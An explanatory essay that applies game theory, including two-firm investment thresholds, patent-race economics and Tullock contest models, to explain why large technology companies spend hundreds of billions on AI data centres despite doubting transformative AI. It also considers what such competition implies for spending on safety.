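# Why firms that doubt transformative AI still spend heavily on it, and what that leaves for safety

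## The spending, the doubts and the question

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spend more on buildings and equipment than any other companies in the world, and most of that money now goes into data centres for artificial intelligence. Their leaders point to customers who want the computing capacity today and to much more capable AI that may be on its way, though some have also said publicly that they may be building too much. Game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, offers one explanation of why they carry on. A company can doubt that the most ambitious kind of AI will arrive and still think it too dangerous to let a rival develop it alone. This matters for AI safety as well as for investors, because a company that builds chiefly to avoid being beaten may see little reason to pay for precautions against a technology it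 does not expect, especially if those precautions slow the company down.

### Capital spending since 2022

Capital expenditure is money a company spends on things it will use for years, such as land, buildings, power equipment and computer chips. Large companies give investors a forecast of this spending, called guidance. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the four companies' guidance at the end of October 2026 and got $720 to 740 billion for the calendar year, up from about $640 billion in January. The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

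In 2022 they spent about $159 billion, the sum of the $127 billion that Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2023) gives for Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the $32 billion it gives for Meta. The total fell slightly to $155 billion in 2023 and then rose to $251 billion in 2024, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (2025). *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives $416 billion for 2025. If the companies keep to their guidance, their 2026 spending will be about four and a half times the 2022 total.

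| Company | 2022 ($bn) | 2025 ($bn) | 2026 guidance, October ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 67.5 | 134.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 28.4 | 118 | 170 |
| Total | about 159 | about 416 | 720–740 |

These company-wide totals include spending on things other than AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division, AWS, accounted for 72 percent of its capital spending in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that capital spending by the same four companies and the software company Oracle grew by 72 percent a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, but noted that the companies do not disclose what share goes to AI. The table also misses some AI spending, because Microsoft rents computing capacity from smaller data-centre operators and rent counts as an operating cost.

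The spending has begun to strain even these companies. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, at $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value on 30 October, partly because of the spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

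The companies could not easily stop at the end of the year, either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, relayed Bloomberg's count of the contracts that the four companies and Oracle have signed for leases, buildings, energy and equipment. Alphabet alone accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year before. Some of the leases run for 30 years. The count also includes short-term orders and some contracts that are not for data centres, but a good part of the money will fall due whether or not AI turns out as its builders hope.

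### What Pichai and Zuckerberg said

Executives have defended the spending as less risky than investing too little. In July 2024, when Alphabet's capital spending was $13 billion a quarter, a Barclays analyst asked whether the industry might be overbuilt within a year. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Alphabet's transcript (2024). He said falling behind would be much worse than having surplus capacity, since the infrastructure has a long useful life and Alphabet could use it elsewhere in its business.

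That second reason is weaker for servers than for buildings, because a building can stay usable until demand catches up and a server usually can't. Fitzgerald records that by the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet was spending $51.4 billion a quarter, and that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years. The other 35 percent went on data centres, with lives of seven to forty years.

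Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said in a September 2025 podcast interview that it would be "very unfortunate" to end up "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). Two hundred billion dollars was nearly three times Meta's capital spending in 2025. He reasoned that if superintelligence (AI that outdoes people) proved possible in three years and Meta had built for five, the company would be out of position on what he expected to be the most important technology in history. *It’s not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that in the same interview he called a collapse of the AI boom "definitely a possibility" and acknowledged that Meta's survival did not depend on AI's success.

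Neither executive gave a probability, so the comparison is incomplete. A loss ten times as large as another but a hundred times less likely is the smaller worry. Because people use "risk" to cover both size and likelihood, it is hard to tell whether Pichai and Zuckerberg thought falling behind was the more likely mistake or only the more damaging one. Neither statement amounts to an admission of disbelief in very capable AI. Pichai was answering a question about surplus capacity and did not mention superintelligence, while Zuckerberg's doubts were about when it would come and whether the boom would last. Their remarks are equally consistent with a firm that thinks very capable AI is probable and one that thinks it is unlikely but too important to miss.

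### An investor's thought experiment

The case for the second reading starts from competition. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that if a company knew for certain that AI would change the world as much as the internet did, but had no rivals, it would take its time. The company would wait for some revenue, see how new cooling systems perform, put power stations in the right places and then build data centres close to fibre-optic cables. It would avoid locking in several years of construction at once, because the chips and designs keep changing. Once everyone has clusters of 100,000 chips, the essay points out, the owners of clusters of 25,000 will have to find some other use for them.

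On this account, real companies hurry because they have competitors. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each have a large cloud business to defend, so when one builds more, the others have a motive to match it. The motive is stronger because land, power and labour are scarce, and whatever one company doesn't buy will go to another. The author concludes that overbuilding "may be perfectly rational".

This essay is an investor's statement of the argument and should not count as evidence for it, since it contains no data on how any company reached its decisions. The central step, that a lone owner would go slowly, rests on intuition and is open to doubt, because an owner with customers waiting loses income by delaying. Such customers seem to exist. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still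 exceeded the company's supply.

Still, the thought experiment separates how much a company believes in AI from how fast it builds, which people tend to confuse. If a firm with complete confidence and no rivals would build slowly, confidence alone cannot explain the rush. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which coordinates the world's central banks, models the rivalry formally and estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. Firms could overinvest in this way even if each one chose well for itself.

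The Sequoia essay, however, does not address the harder case of a firm with little confidence and several competitors. It considers a lone owner with full confidence and no competitors, and showing that this owner would go slowly does not show that the firm should go fast.

### Five terms

To state that harder case exactly takes a few terms from economics and probability.

Transformative AI means AI that can do most economically valuable work. A system would qualify if it could write a bank's software, keep its accounts, draft its contracts, deal with its customers and run its branches, and do similar work in most other industries, but not if it could only write nearly all of the software. Companies more often use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The differences between these ideas seldom affect the argument about investment, which depends only on the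 technology being valuable enough to upend the business of any company that lacks it.

A credence is the probability that a decision-maker assigns to a claim. Suppose a company director thinks one dollar is a fair price for a ticket that pays ten dollars if transformative AI arrives within ten years. The director's credence in its arrival by then is 10 percent. The credence that someone will reach transformative AI within a firm's planning period is usually written *p*, so here *p* = 0.1. A credence describes a state of mind and can be badly mistaken. Two directors of the same company may also hold different credences, so speaking of what "the firm" believes is a simplification.

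The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and has a 10 percent chance of bringing in $150 billion. Its expected receipts are 0.1 × $150 billion = $15 billion, so its expected value after costs is $5 billion. A company that starts the programme has a 90 percent chance of losing its whole stake, but going ahead is still the better choice if the company can survive the loss and cares only about the average. It can therefore be reasonable to pay for something that will probably fail, if the possible return is large enough relative to the cost.

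In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing course alone. Two supermarkets in a small town are deciding whether to open on Sundays. Opening costs each of them $2,000 in wages, and the townspeople will buy no more in total than before, but a shop that opens alone takes $5,000 of profit from the other. If one shop stays shut, the other gains $3,000 by opening. If one opens, the other loses $2,000 by opening too, but $5,000 by staying shut. Each shop therefore does better by opening, whatever the other does, so both open and both end up poorer than if they had stayed shut. That outcome is the equilibrium, and the shops can reach it even if neither owner believes that Sunday trade has any future.

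A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate of transformative AI is 5 percent a year, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. At 1 percent a year, the ten-year chance is just under 10 percent. A manager who would be astonished to see transformative AI next year may therefore still have a *p* for the next decade that is too large to ignore. Hazard rates can also describe a race, in which a firm that spends more raises its chance each year of being the one to succeed.

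### Two questions about rational spending

Can it be rational for a firm to spend very large sums on transformative AI while having a low credence in it? Rational here means only that the firm picks the course with the highest expected value, given its credences and what it expects its rivals to do. Rivalry could make the spending rational, just as fear of losing customers was enough to make both supermarkets open. But a supermarket was certain to lose customers if it stayed shut while the other opened. An AI company loses its business to a rival's transformative AI only if such AI arrives, so it has to multiply that loss by *p*. If *p* is small enough, the expected loss is less than the cost of the spending, and the argument from rivalry fails.

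If rivalry does keep such firms spending, how much safety work can the resulting equilibrium sustain? Some safety work already pays for itself, because customers want reliable products and courts punish firms for harmful ones. Other work, such as research on keeping control of systems more capable than any that exist today, benefits a firm only if those systems arrive and would otherwise cause a disaster. A firm with a low *p* discounts that benefit just as it discounts the prize. The threat of a rival getting there first gives the firm an extra reason to spend on the prize, but it is far from obvious that it adds any reason to spend on precautions. Firms that doubt the technology will arrive could, in principle, race to build it while spending little on protection against it.

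This argument assumes that firms spend because they are competing with one another, even though they doubt that transformative AI will arrive. But they may think it likely, they may be meeting ordinary demand for computing that would justify the data centres without it, or their managers may be making a mistake. Such a mistake would have precedents. Fortune (2026) reported that the BIS, in its annual report for 2026, likened the AI boom to earlier investment booms that ended in recession. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company, and outsiders can't tell which apply by looking at its data centres.

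## When a rival makes investing worthwhile at low odds

Fear of a rival is a common explanation for the spending. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting transformative AI, raises the possibility that firms spend because "falling behind a competitor that achieves it first would be catastrophic", rather than because they expect the technology soon. Whether it is worth paying to avoid such a loss depends on how likely the loss is, how much the investment costs and how much protection it gives. A model with two firms is enough to combine these into one number, the lowest credence at which investing is worthwhile.

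### Two firms and one prize

Two equal firms each own a business worth *B*. Each decides whether to try for transformative AI without knowing the other's choice. With probability *p*, the technology is attainable within the planning period, and any firm that tries will reach it. If both try, each is equally likely to get there first. The first firm to reach it is then worth *W* in total, and the other is worth nothing. If the technology is out of reach or neither firm tries, both keep *B*.

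The net cost of trying to build transformative AI, *K*, is the firm's spending minus its ordinary returns. Ordinary returns are the income the investment earns even if transformative AI never arrives, such as cloud and advertising revenue.

Suppose first that the rival stays out. A firm that also stays out keeps *B* for certain. A firm that invests gets *W* with probability *p* and keeps *B* otherwise, and pays *K* either way. Investing is at least as good when

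*pW* + (1 − *p*)*B* − *K* ≥ *B*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ *K*/(*W* − *B*).

Success brings a gain of only *W* − *B*, because the firm gives up its old business to get the new one.

Now suppose that the rival invests. The old business survives only if the technology proves out of reach, so staying out is worth (1 − *p*)*B*. Investing adds an even chance of *W* if the technology works:

*pW*/2 + (1 − *p*)*B* − *K* ≥ (1 − *p*)*B*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 2*K*/*W*.

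*B* no longer appears in the condition. If the technology works, the firm loses its old business whether it or a rival wins, so it no longer treats that loss as a consequence of its own success.

Let *W* be $3,000 billion, *B* $2,000 billion and *K* $100 billion. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any company. If the rival stays out, investing is worthwhile when the firm's credence is above 100/1,000, or 10 percent. If the rival invests, the threshold falls to 200/3,000, or about 6.7 percent. The rival's entry halves the firm's chance of winning, which makes investing less attractive. But it also means the firm can no longer keep its old business by staying out if the technology works, which makes investing more attractive. With these numbers, the second effect is larger.

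The stake, the difference to a firm between winning and losing, is the full $3,000 billion. Two thirds of it is displacement loss, the existing business a firm loses when a rival gets transformative AI first.

### From shared restraint to a race

At a credence below 6.7 percent, neither firm invests, whatever it expects the other to do. Between 6.7 and 10 percent, each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The firms' expected values at 8 percent are as follows, in billions of dollars, with the first firm's value first.

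| | Second firm stays out | Second firm invests |
|---|---|---|
| First firm stays out | 2,000 and 2,000 | 1,840 and 1,980 |
| First firm invests | 1,980 and 1,840 | 1,860 and 1,860 |

The 1,860 is 8 percent of $1,500 billion (half the prize), plus 92 percent of $2,000 billion, minus the $100 billion cost. The first firm does better by matching the second. It gets 2,000 rather than 1,980 by staying out when the second stays out, and 1,860 rather than 1,840 by investing when the second invests. There are thus two Nash equilibria, one in which both abstain and one in which both invest. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each firm would hold back if it were sure that the other would.

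A firm is seldom sure whether its rival will invest. At a credence of 8 percent, investing gains it $20 billion if the rival invests and loses it $20 billion if the rival does not, so it should invest if it thinks the rival more likely than not to do so. At 7 percent it would need to be about 86 percent confident that the rival was investing, while at 9 percent a 22 percent chance would be enough. Within this range, a firm that doubts the technology can still have reason to invest because it suspects that a competitor will. News that a rival has ordered a large data centre could therefore lead a firm to invest, even if the news gave no information about whether transformative AI is possible.

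If the firms put the odds of the technology working above 10 percent, each invests regardless of what the other does. At 12 percent, for example, a firm that invests alone expects $2,020 billion and its rival expects $1,760 billion. If both invest, each expects $1,840 billion, $160 billion less than if both had abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that led both supermarkets to open on Sundays. The spending accounts for $100 billion of each firm's loss. The other $60 billion comes from the 12 percent chance that the technology works and replaces two businesses worth a combined $4,000 billion with one worth $3,000 billion.

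The model assumes *p* is the same however many firms invest. If a second firm's effort made the technology more likely to arrive, joining the race would also increase the risk to the old businesses. If *p* rose from 8 to 10 percent when both firms invest, the gain from matching a rival would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion. The table also leaves out any chance that the technology causes a disaster, which matters a lot when firms consider pausing.

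"Worse off" here refers to the firms' owners. Their customers may be better off. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the profit a better AI model takes from competitors is about three quarters of the benefit that users get without paying for it. Under the same pricing assumption, a planner acting for society would value a small improvement in a model 17 percent more than the firm that makes it does. By that measure firms invest too little, whereas *The AI investment race* finds that they invest too much. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first paper estimates the harm to competitors while holding rivals' strategies fixed. It therefore leaves out how one firm's spending leads rivals to spend more, which is why the firms in the table end up investing together.

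### Replacing a business and defending it

Economists worked out both halves of this calculation while studying patents. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, starts from Kenneth Arrow's 1962 comparison of what a monopolist and a firm in a competitive industry each gain by inventing a cheaper production process. The monopolist already earns a large profit, which the invention only replaces with a larger one. The competitive firm earns next to nothing beforehand, so almost the whole profit from the invention is a gain. Economists call this reduction in the monopolist's gain the replacement effect, and it is the *B* subtracted from *W* in the two-firm model.

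Google may be facing this pressure. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reports that Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said AI Mode, its conversational form of search, earns less from its users and slowed the growth of search advertising. Google did not say by how much. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that search revenue grew by 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. A newcomer with no search advertising would have no such revenue to lose. Google still offers AI Mode, which makes sense if it expects that users would otherwise get their answers from a rival's AI.

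Arrow's monopolist had no such worry, because Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent anything. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption and modeled a monopolist and a newcomer competing for a patent on a new technology, with the patent certain to go to whichever spent more. Suppose the monopolist earns $100 million a year, but if the newcomer gets the patent, the two will compete and earn $35 million each. The newcomer will then pay up to $35 million a year for the patent, while the monopolist will pay up to $65 million, the profit it would lose if the newcomer got it. Two competing firms usually earn less in total than one monopolist. Because of this gap, known as the efficiency effect, the monopolist outbids the newcomer and patents the technology first to keep it out.

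This is the best-known argument for defensive investment, but it only partly applies to transformative AI. The efficiency effect depends on the old technology staying good enough to compete with the new. Arrow called an invention drastic if the old technology no longer limits what the owner of the new one can charge. A newcomer with the patent on a drastic invention would become a monopolist itself, so it would value the patent as highly as the incumbent does. Transformative AI would be drastic in this sense if it left the losing firm with nothing.

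Uncertainty further weakens the incumbent's motive to invest. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) replaced the auction's certain outcome with a race in which spending raises a firm's chance of success without guaranteeing it, and found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger. Gilbert attributes this to the replacement effect, in which the incumbent has an existing profit that its own success would destroy, and which it could keep if the challenger fails. He adds that the result can reverse if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new.

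If one firm in the two-firm example has no existing business, its *B* is zero. Against a rival that stays out, this newcomer invests once its credence reaches 100/3,000, or 3.3 percent, whereas the established firm needed 10 percent. At 5 percent the newcomer invests alone, and the established firm does better to accept a one-in-twenty chance of ruin than to spend $100 billion on halving it. At 8 percent the newcomer invests whatever the established firm does, and the established firm then has to follow. Two established firms with the same 8 percent credence could both have stayed out. A newcomer removes that possibility, even if nobody's opinion of the technology has changed.

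Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, named the two motives the profit incentive and the competitive threat, and showed that the outcome of a patent race between two firms depends on which is stronger. In the example with two established firms, the profit incentive corresponds to the $1,000 billion a firm gains by succeeding when nobody threatens it, and the competitive threat to the $3,000 billion difference between winning and losing. A firm that matches its rival has only an even chance of winning, so it should count half of that difference, $1,500 billion. The threshold falls when the rival invests because this is still more than $1,000 billion.

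### When customers pay for the data centres

Both thresholds are proportional to *K*, so a company's ordinary business matters as much as its view of transformative AI. Suppose each firm had to spend $500 billion and the other numbers stayed the same.

| Ordinary returns ($bn) | Net cost ($bn) | Lowest credence if the rival stays out | Lowest credence if the rival invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 20% | 13.3% |
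| 400 | 100 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 450 | 50 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 490 | 10 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 500 or more | none | none needed | none needed |

In the last row, the firm should build even if it is certain that transformative AI will never arrive, so neither rivalry nor a low credence is needed to explain the investment. In the rows above it, the net cost is a small difference between two large sums, so a modest error in forecasting cloud revenue can change the decision. If a firm expects $400 billion of ordinary returns and gets 10 percent less, its net cost rises to $140 billion and its thresholds rise to 14 and 9.3 percent. A firm with a credence of 8 percent should then have stayed out, even if its rival invested.

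Demand for cloud services was strong in the third quarter of 2026. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to EconoTimes. Chittum reports that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48 percent. Pichai (2026) had told investors in July, on the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, that customers had signed up for $514 billion of Google Cloud services not yet delivered and that the company was still short of capacity.

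Alphabet's capital spending nevertheless exceeded the $42.3 billion its operations generated in the quarter, leaving free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion, after minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter. Gerut reports that Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion in June by selling new shares to help pay for the construction. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the year.

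Neither set of figures shows whether ordinary returns cover the spending. Free cash flow subtracts the full price of a server when the company pays for it, although the server may earn money for six years. A company can therefore run out of cash while making only good investments, particularly if it is growing fast. Operating income has the opposite problem, because it spreads a server's cost over its life and hardly reflects data centres still under construction. Google Cloud's profit shows that the equipment already in use is earning well, but it is much weaker evidence about equipment that Alphabet has just ordered.

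A better test compares annual revenue with annual costs. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is in a financial bubble, proposes that AI revenue should cover three costs each year: the purchase price divided by the equipment's years of useful life, the running costs, and the return that investors require on the capital. For example, if $60 billion of servers last six years and cost $5 billion a year to run, and investors require 10 percent, the servers have to bring in 10 + 5 + 6 = $21 billion a year. If they are obsolete after four years, they have to bring in $26 billion a year. According to the study, cloud companies build partly to avoid losing customers, but this defensive spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns little.

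A company may pass this test on its total spending but fail it on the last part. For example, customers might fully repay the first $400 billion of data centres but only half of the next $100 billion. Rivalry or a belief in transformative AI would then have to justify the remaining $50 billion, a gap that would be hard to see from a healthy average return on the full $500 billion.

Some of the demand may also depend on how likely other people think transformative AI is. Pichai listed "leading labs", which train their own models, among the buyers of Google's AI infrastructure. If investors finance such a lab because they hope for transformative AI, its payments look like ordinary cloud revenue to Alphabet but will shrink if the investors lose hope. *The AI investment race* describes a tighter version of this, in which companies that trade with one another also own shares in one another, and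 concludes that such circular financing makes a bust more likely. Revenue that depends on investors' hopes for transformative AI is not an ordinary return in the strict sense, because it would not last if everyone gave up on the technology.

It is therefore unclear how much of the spending ordinary demand will repay. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, think the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in step with the investment. If they are right, current revenue is well short of what the firms need, though growth in ordinary cloud business could supply part of the difference. The risk of bankruptcy also matters for the two-firm model, which assumes that a firm cares only about its average result. A firm that could go bankrupt by losing *K* should require better odds than the model's minimum before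 investing.

### Where the argument fails

A rival's entry lowers the threshold only if 2*K*/*W* is smaller than *K*/(*W* − *B*), which requires *B* to be more than half of *W*. In other words, the prize must be worth less than the two existing businesses combined. This is awkward for anyone who argues both that transformative AI would be immensely valuable and that fear of rivals makes it worth pursuing at low odds. If *B* falls to $500 billion, a firm invests once its credence reaches 4 percent if its rival stays out, but 6.7 percent if its rival invests. The rival's entry then discourages investment, because it halves the firm's chance of winning and the firm has little existing business to protect.

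With a prize of $30,000 billion and *B* back at $2,000 billion, the thresholds are about 0.4 percent if the rival stays out and 0.7 percent if it invests. Both are very low because the prize is so large. The rival's investment makes investing slightly less attractive.

The defensive argument therefore fits a technology that would destroy large existing profits and return only part of them to the winner. Transformative AI could be like that if competition or regulation passed most of its benefits on to customers, but not if it made its owner many times richer than today's largest companies.

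More rivals also weaken the case for investing. If four equal firms invest, each wins a quarter of the time and needs a credence of 4*K*/*W*, or 13.3 percent in the original example, compared with 10 percent if all the others stayed out. These figures assume a fixed cost of entry, but firms that can choose how much to spend may spend less when they face more rivals.

A late firm may also be able to copy the winner or buy a licence. Suppose that a firm that never invested could still salvage $1,000 billion this way, with the winner's prize unchanged. It would have less to lose by staying out, so the lowest odds at which investing is worthwhile against an investing rival would rise from 6.7 to 10 percent. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, found that a firm can even benefit from its rival's discovery when licensing or imitation is possible, and that industry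 leaders develop major innovations only if imitation is difficult. Licensing also undermines the classic case for pre-emptive patenting. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell patent rights to each other, the more efficient developer always wins the race and the incumbent has no reason to pre-empt it.

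Even when a firm can copy a rival's model, it may have reason to invest early, because it may need its own data centres to run the copy. If only firms that had already built data centres could salvage the $1,000 billion, the threshold against an investing rival would fall to 5 percent, because even the loser of the race would get something for its money. A late firm is worse off if it has to develop the technology from scratch. Gilbert describes a case in which two owners of the same invention would compete until neither made a profit. In that case, once one firm has succeeded, no rational second firm would pay to follow, so the first keeps the market to itself even without a patent.

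Finally, investing may not prevent the loss. If a third party is going to reach transformative AI first whatever the two firms do, they will lose their old businesses whether or not they spend, so the size of that loss gives them no reason to invest. The case for investing depends on how much the money improves a firm's chance of winning. The threshold of 6.7 percent assumed that it raised this chance from zero to one half. A firm so far behind that spending $100 billion would give it only a one-in-ten chance needs a credence of 100/300, or 33 percent, which most people would not consider low odds.

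How far a firm can fall behind before it gives up depends on how the technology develops. In some of the patent races that Gilbert surveys, a firm is certain to make the discovery once it has done enough research. A follower that falls well behind in such a race gives up, and the leader carries on as if it had no rival. If discovery depends on luck as well as experience, a follower can overtake the leader. It may even spend more than the leader, which can ease off and rely on the research it has already done.

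## How much firms spend when every contestant pays

A company that enters the race also has to decide how much to spend. The two-firm model fixed the cost of trying at $100 billion, but a real company can build one data centre or fifty, and its chance of winning depends on how its spending compares with its rivals'. Economists call this kind of competition a contest. Every participant pays for its own effort, but only one or a few win a prize. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, contrasts this with the part of economics where people voluntarily trade well-defined property rights. Nobody yet owns the market for transformative AI, so a company can't buy it and has to compete for it.

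### A lottery in which dollars buy the tickets

The best-known model is the Tullock contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study how much people spend on lobbying for government favours. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends $30 billion while its rivals spend a combined $70 billion has a 30 percent chance.

Let *V* be the stake, *x* the firm's own net spending and *Y* the combined net spending of its rivals, with *p* the credence as before. Compared with losing the race for certain, the firm expects to gain

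*pV* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

Each extra ticket improves the firm's odds by less than the one before. The firm should therefore keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to the first term, which happens when *pVY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If *n* identical firms all do this, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and each firm spends

*x* = *pV*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Suppose the credence is 5 percent, the stake is $20 trillion and there are four firms. The expected value of the stake, *pV*, is $1 trillion. Each firm spends 3/16 of that, or $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion. These figures are illustrative and net of ordinary returns. They cover the whole contest, which could last many years, so they are not comparable with a single year's capital spending.

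| Identical firms | Net spending per firm ($bn) | Combined net spending ($bn) | Share of *pV* used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 50% |
| 4 | 187.5 | 750 | 75% |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 90% |

The last column shows what economists call rent dissipation, the contestants' combined spending as a share of the prize's value. With more rivals, each firm spends less but the total rises. Credence and stake affect spending only through their product, *pV*, so four firms with a credence of 50 percent and a stake of $2 trillion would spend exactly as much. We therefore can't tell from a company's budget alone how likely it thinks transformative AI is.

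Each of the four firms has a one-in-four chance of winning a stake with an expected value of $1 trillion, so after its spending it expects to be $62.5 billion better off than a firm that is sure to lose. As in the two-firm model, it may still be worse off than if nobody had raced. If each firm has a $2 trillion business to lose, the winner gains $18 trillion and the three losers lose $6 trillion between them. A 5 percent chance of that $12 trillion net gain is worth $600 billion, which is less than the $750 billion the firms spend. Each firm therefore expects to lose $37.5 billion, but it would expect to lose $100 billion if it alone dropped out.

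### When the highest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, the firm that spends the most wins for certain and the others get nothing for their money. No set of fixed budgets can be an equilibrium. If all four firms planned to spend $187.5 billion, any one of them could spend a dollar more and win. If one firm planned to spend so much that the others gave up, it could cut its budget and still win, but then the others would have a reason to compete again. Each firm's budget therefore has to be unpredictable to its rivals, so the equilibrium is a range of possible budgets with a probability for each.

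In the example, the budgets range from zero to $1 trillion, the expected value of a 5 percent chance of $20 trillion. A firm will choose at random among them only if they all have the same expected profit. A budget of zero costs nothing and never wins, so that profit must be zero. A firm that spends $400 billion, for instance, must have a 40 percent chance of outspending the other three. Together the firms expect to win $1 trillion and make no profit, so they must spend $1 trillion on average, or $250 billion each. The total varies a lot from one race to the next. A given firm spends less than $125 billion half the time, while the largest of the four budgets averages about $570 billion.

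Economists can move between the two models by raising each firm's spending to a power *r* before working out its share of the tickets. With *r* = 1 this is the ordinary lottery, and a higher *r* gives a bigger advantage to whoever spends more. Identical firms then spend *r* times as much as in the ordinary lottery. With four firms, an *r* of 4/3 brings total spending to $1 trillion and expected profit to zero. At higher values of *r*, the firms have to randomise how much they spend.

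*r* should be high if computing power decides the race, and low if ideas or luck matter more. At *r* = 0.5, the four firms would spend only $375 billion. Estimated spending therefore varies widely with *r*, which nobody can observe directly for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Real managers may also depart from the equilibrium, since people who play such contests for money in laboratories tend to overspend.

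### A doubtful firm with a confident rival

So far all the firms have had the same credence. Now suppose there are two firms, and multiply each one's credence by its stake to get *v*₁ for the first and *v*₂ for the second. In the lottery, the last dollar just pays for itself at both firms when *v*₁*x*₂ and *v*₂*x*₁ each equal (*x*₁ + *x*₂)². The firms therefore spend in proportion to *v*₁ and *v*₂, and the second firm spends

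*x*₂ = *v*₁*v*₂²/(*v*₁ + *v*₂)².

If both firms put the chance of transformative AI at 2 percent, each spends 0.5 percent of the stake, or $100 billion out of $20 trillion. If the rival puts it at 20 percent instead, the more doubtful firm spends only about 0.17 percent of the stake.

| Rival's credence | Doubtful firm's spending ($bn) | Rival's spending ($bn) | Doubtful firm's chance of winning if the technology works |
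|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 44 | 67% |
| 2% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 5% | 82 | 204 | 29% |
| 20% | 33 | 331 | 9% |

A doubtful firm spends more when it has a rival, because alone it could win by spending almost nothing. Its best budget rises until the rival spends $100 billion, then falls, because the rival is spending so much that another dollar hardly improves the firm's odds. Once rivals spend $400 billion, the value of a 2 percent chance of $20 trillion, the doubtful firm should spend nothing. Two firms with credences of 20 percent would together spend $2 trillion, and a third would then need a credence above 10 percent to spend anything.

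The effect is stronger in an all-pay auction. Two firms that each see a 2 percent chance of transformative AI would spend $200 billion each on average. If one of them instead saw a 20 percent chance, the other would stay out nine times in ten, which lowers its average spending to $20 billion.

Fear of a rival can explain why a doubtful firm spends something, but in these models the firm spends less the more its rival believes in the technology. That makes it hard to argue that a few enthusiastic firms can push the rest of the industry into spending heavily, so doubtful firms' large budgets need another explanation.

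One possible explanation is displacement loss. Suppose the winner gains $16 trillion of new business. The doubtful firm also has an old business worth $4 trillion, which it loses if its rival wins, while the confident firm has nothing else at stake. Protecting the old business raises the doubtful firm's spending in the lottery from $26 billion to $40 billion. That is a large proportional increase, but it is small compared with the rival's budget of about $316 billion. A firm with a tenth of its rival's credence would need ten times the stake to match its spending.

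Ordinary returns can have a larger effect. Suppose the stake is again $20 trillion for both firms, but the doubtful one is a cloud company that recovers 80 cents of every dollar from customers, while its rival is a laboratory that recovers nothing. If the odds of winning depend on how much each firm builds, the cloud company now builds $444 billion worth of data centres instead of $33 billion worth, at a net cost of $89 billion. It can be quite sceptical and still spend enough to look convinced, because its customers cover most of the cost.

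The calculation also assumes that the firms disagree even though neither is better informed. If one firm is better informed, the result changes. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2014) studied Tullock contests in which the prize is worth the same to everyone but some players know more about its value. When one of two players is better informed, both spend the same amount on average, but the less informed player wins more often.

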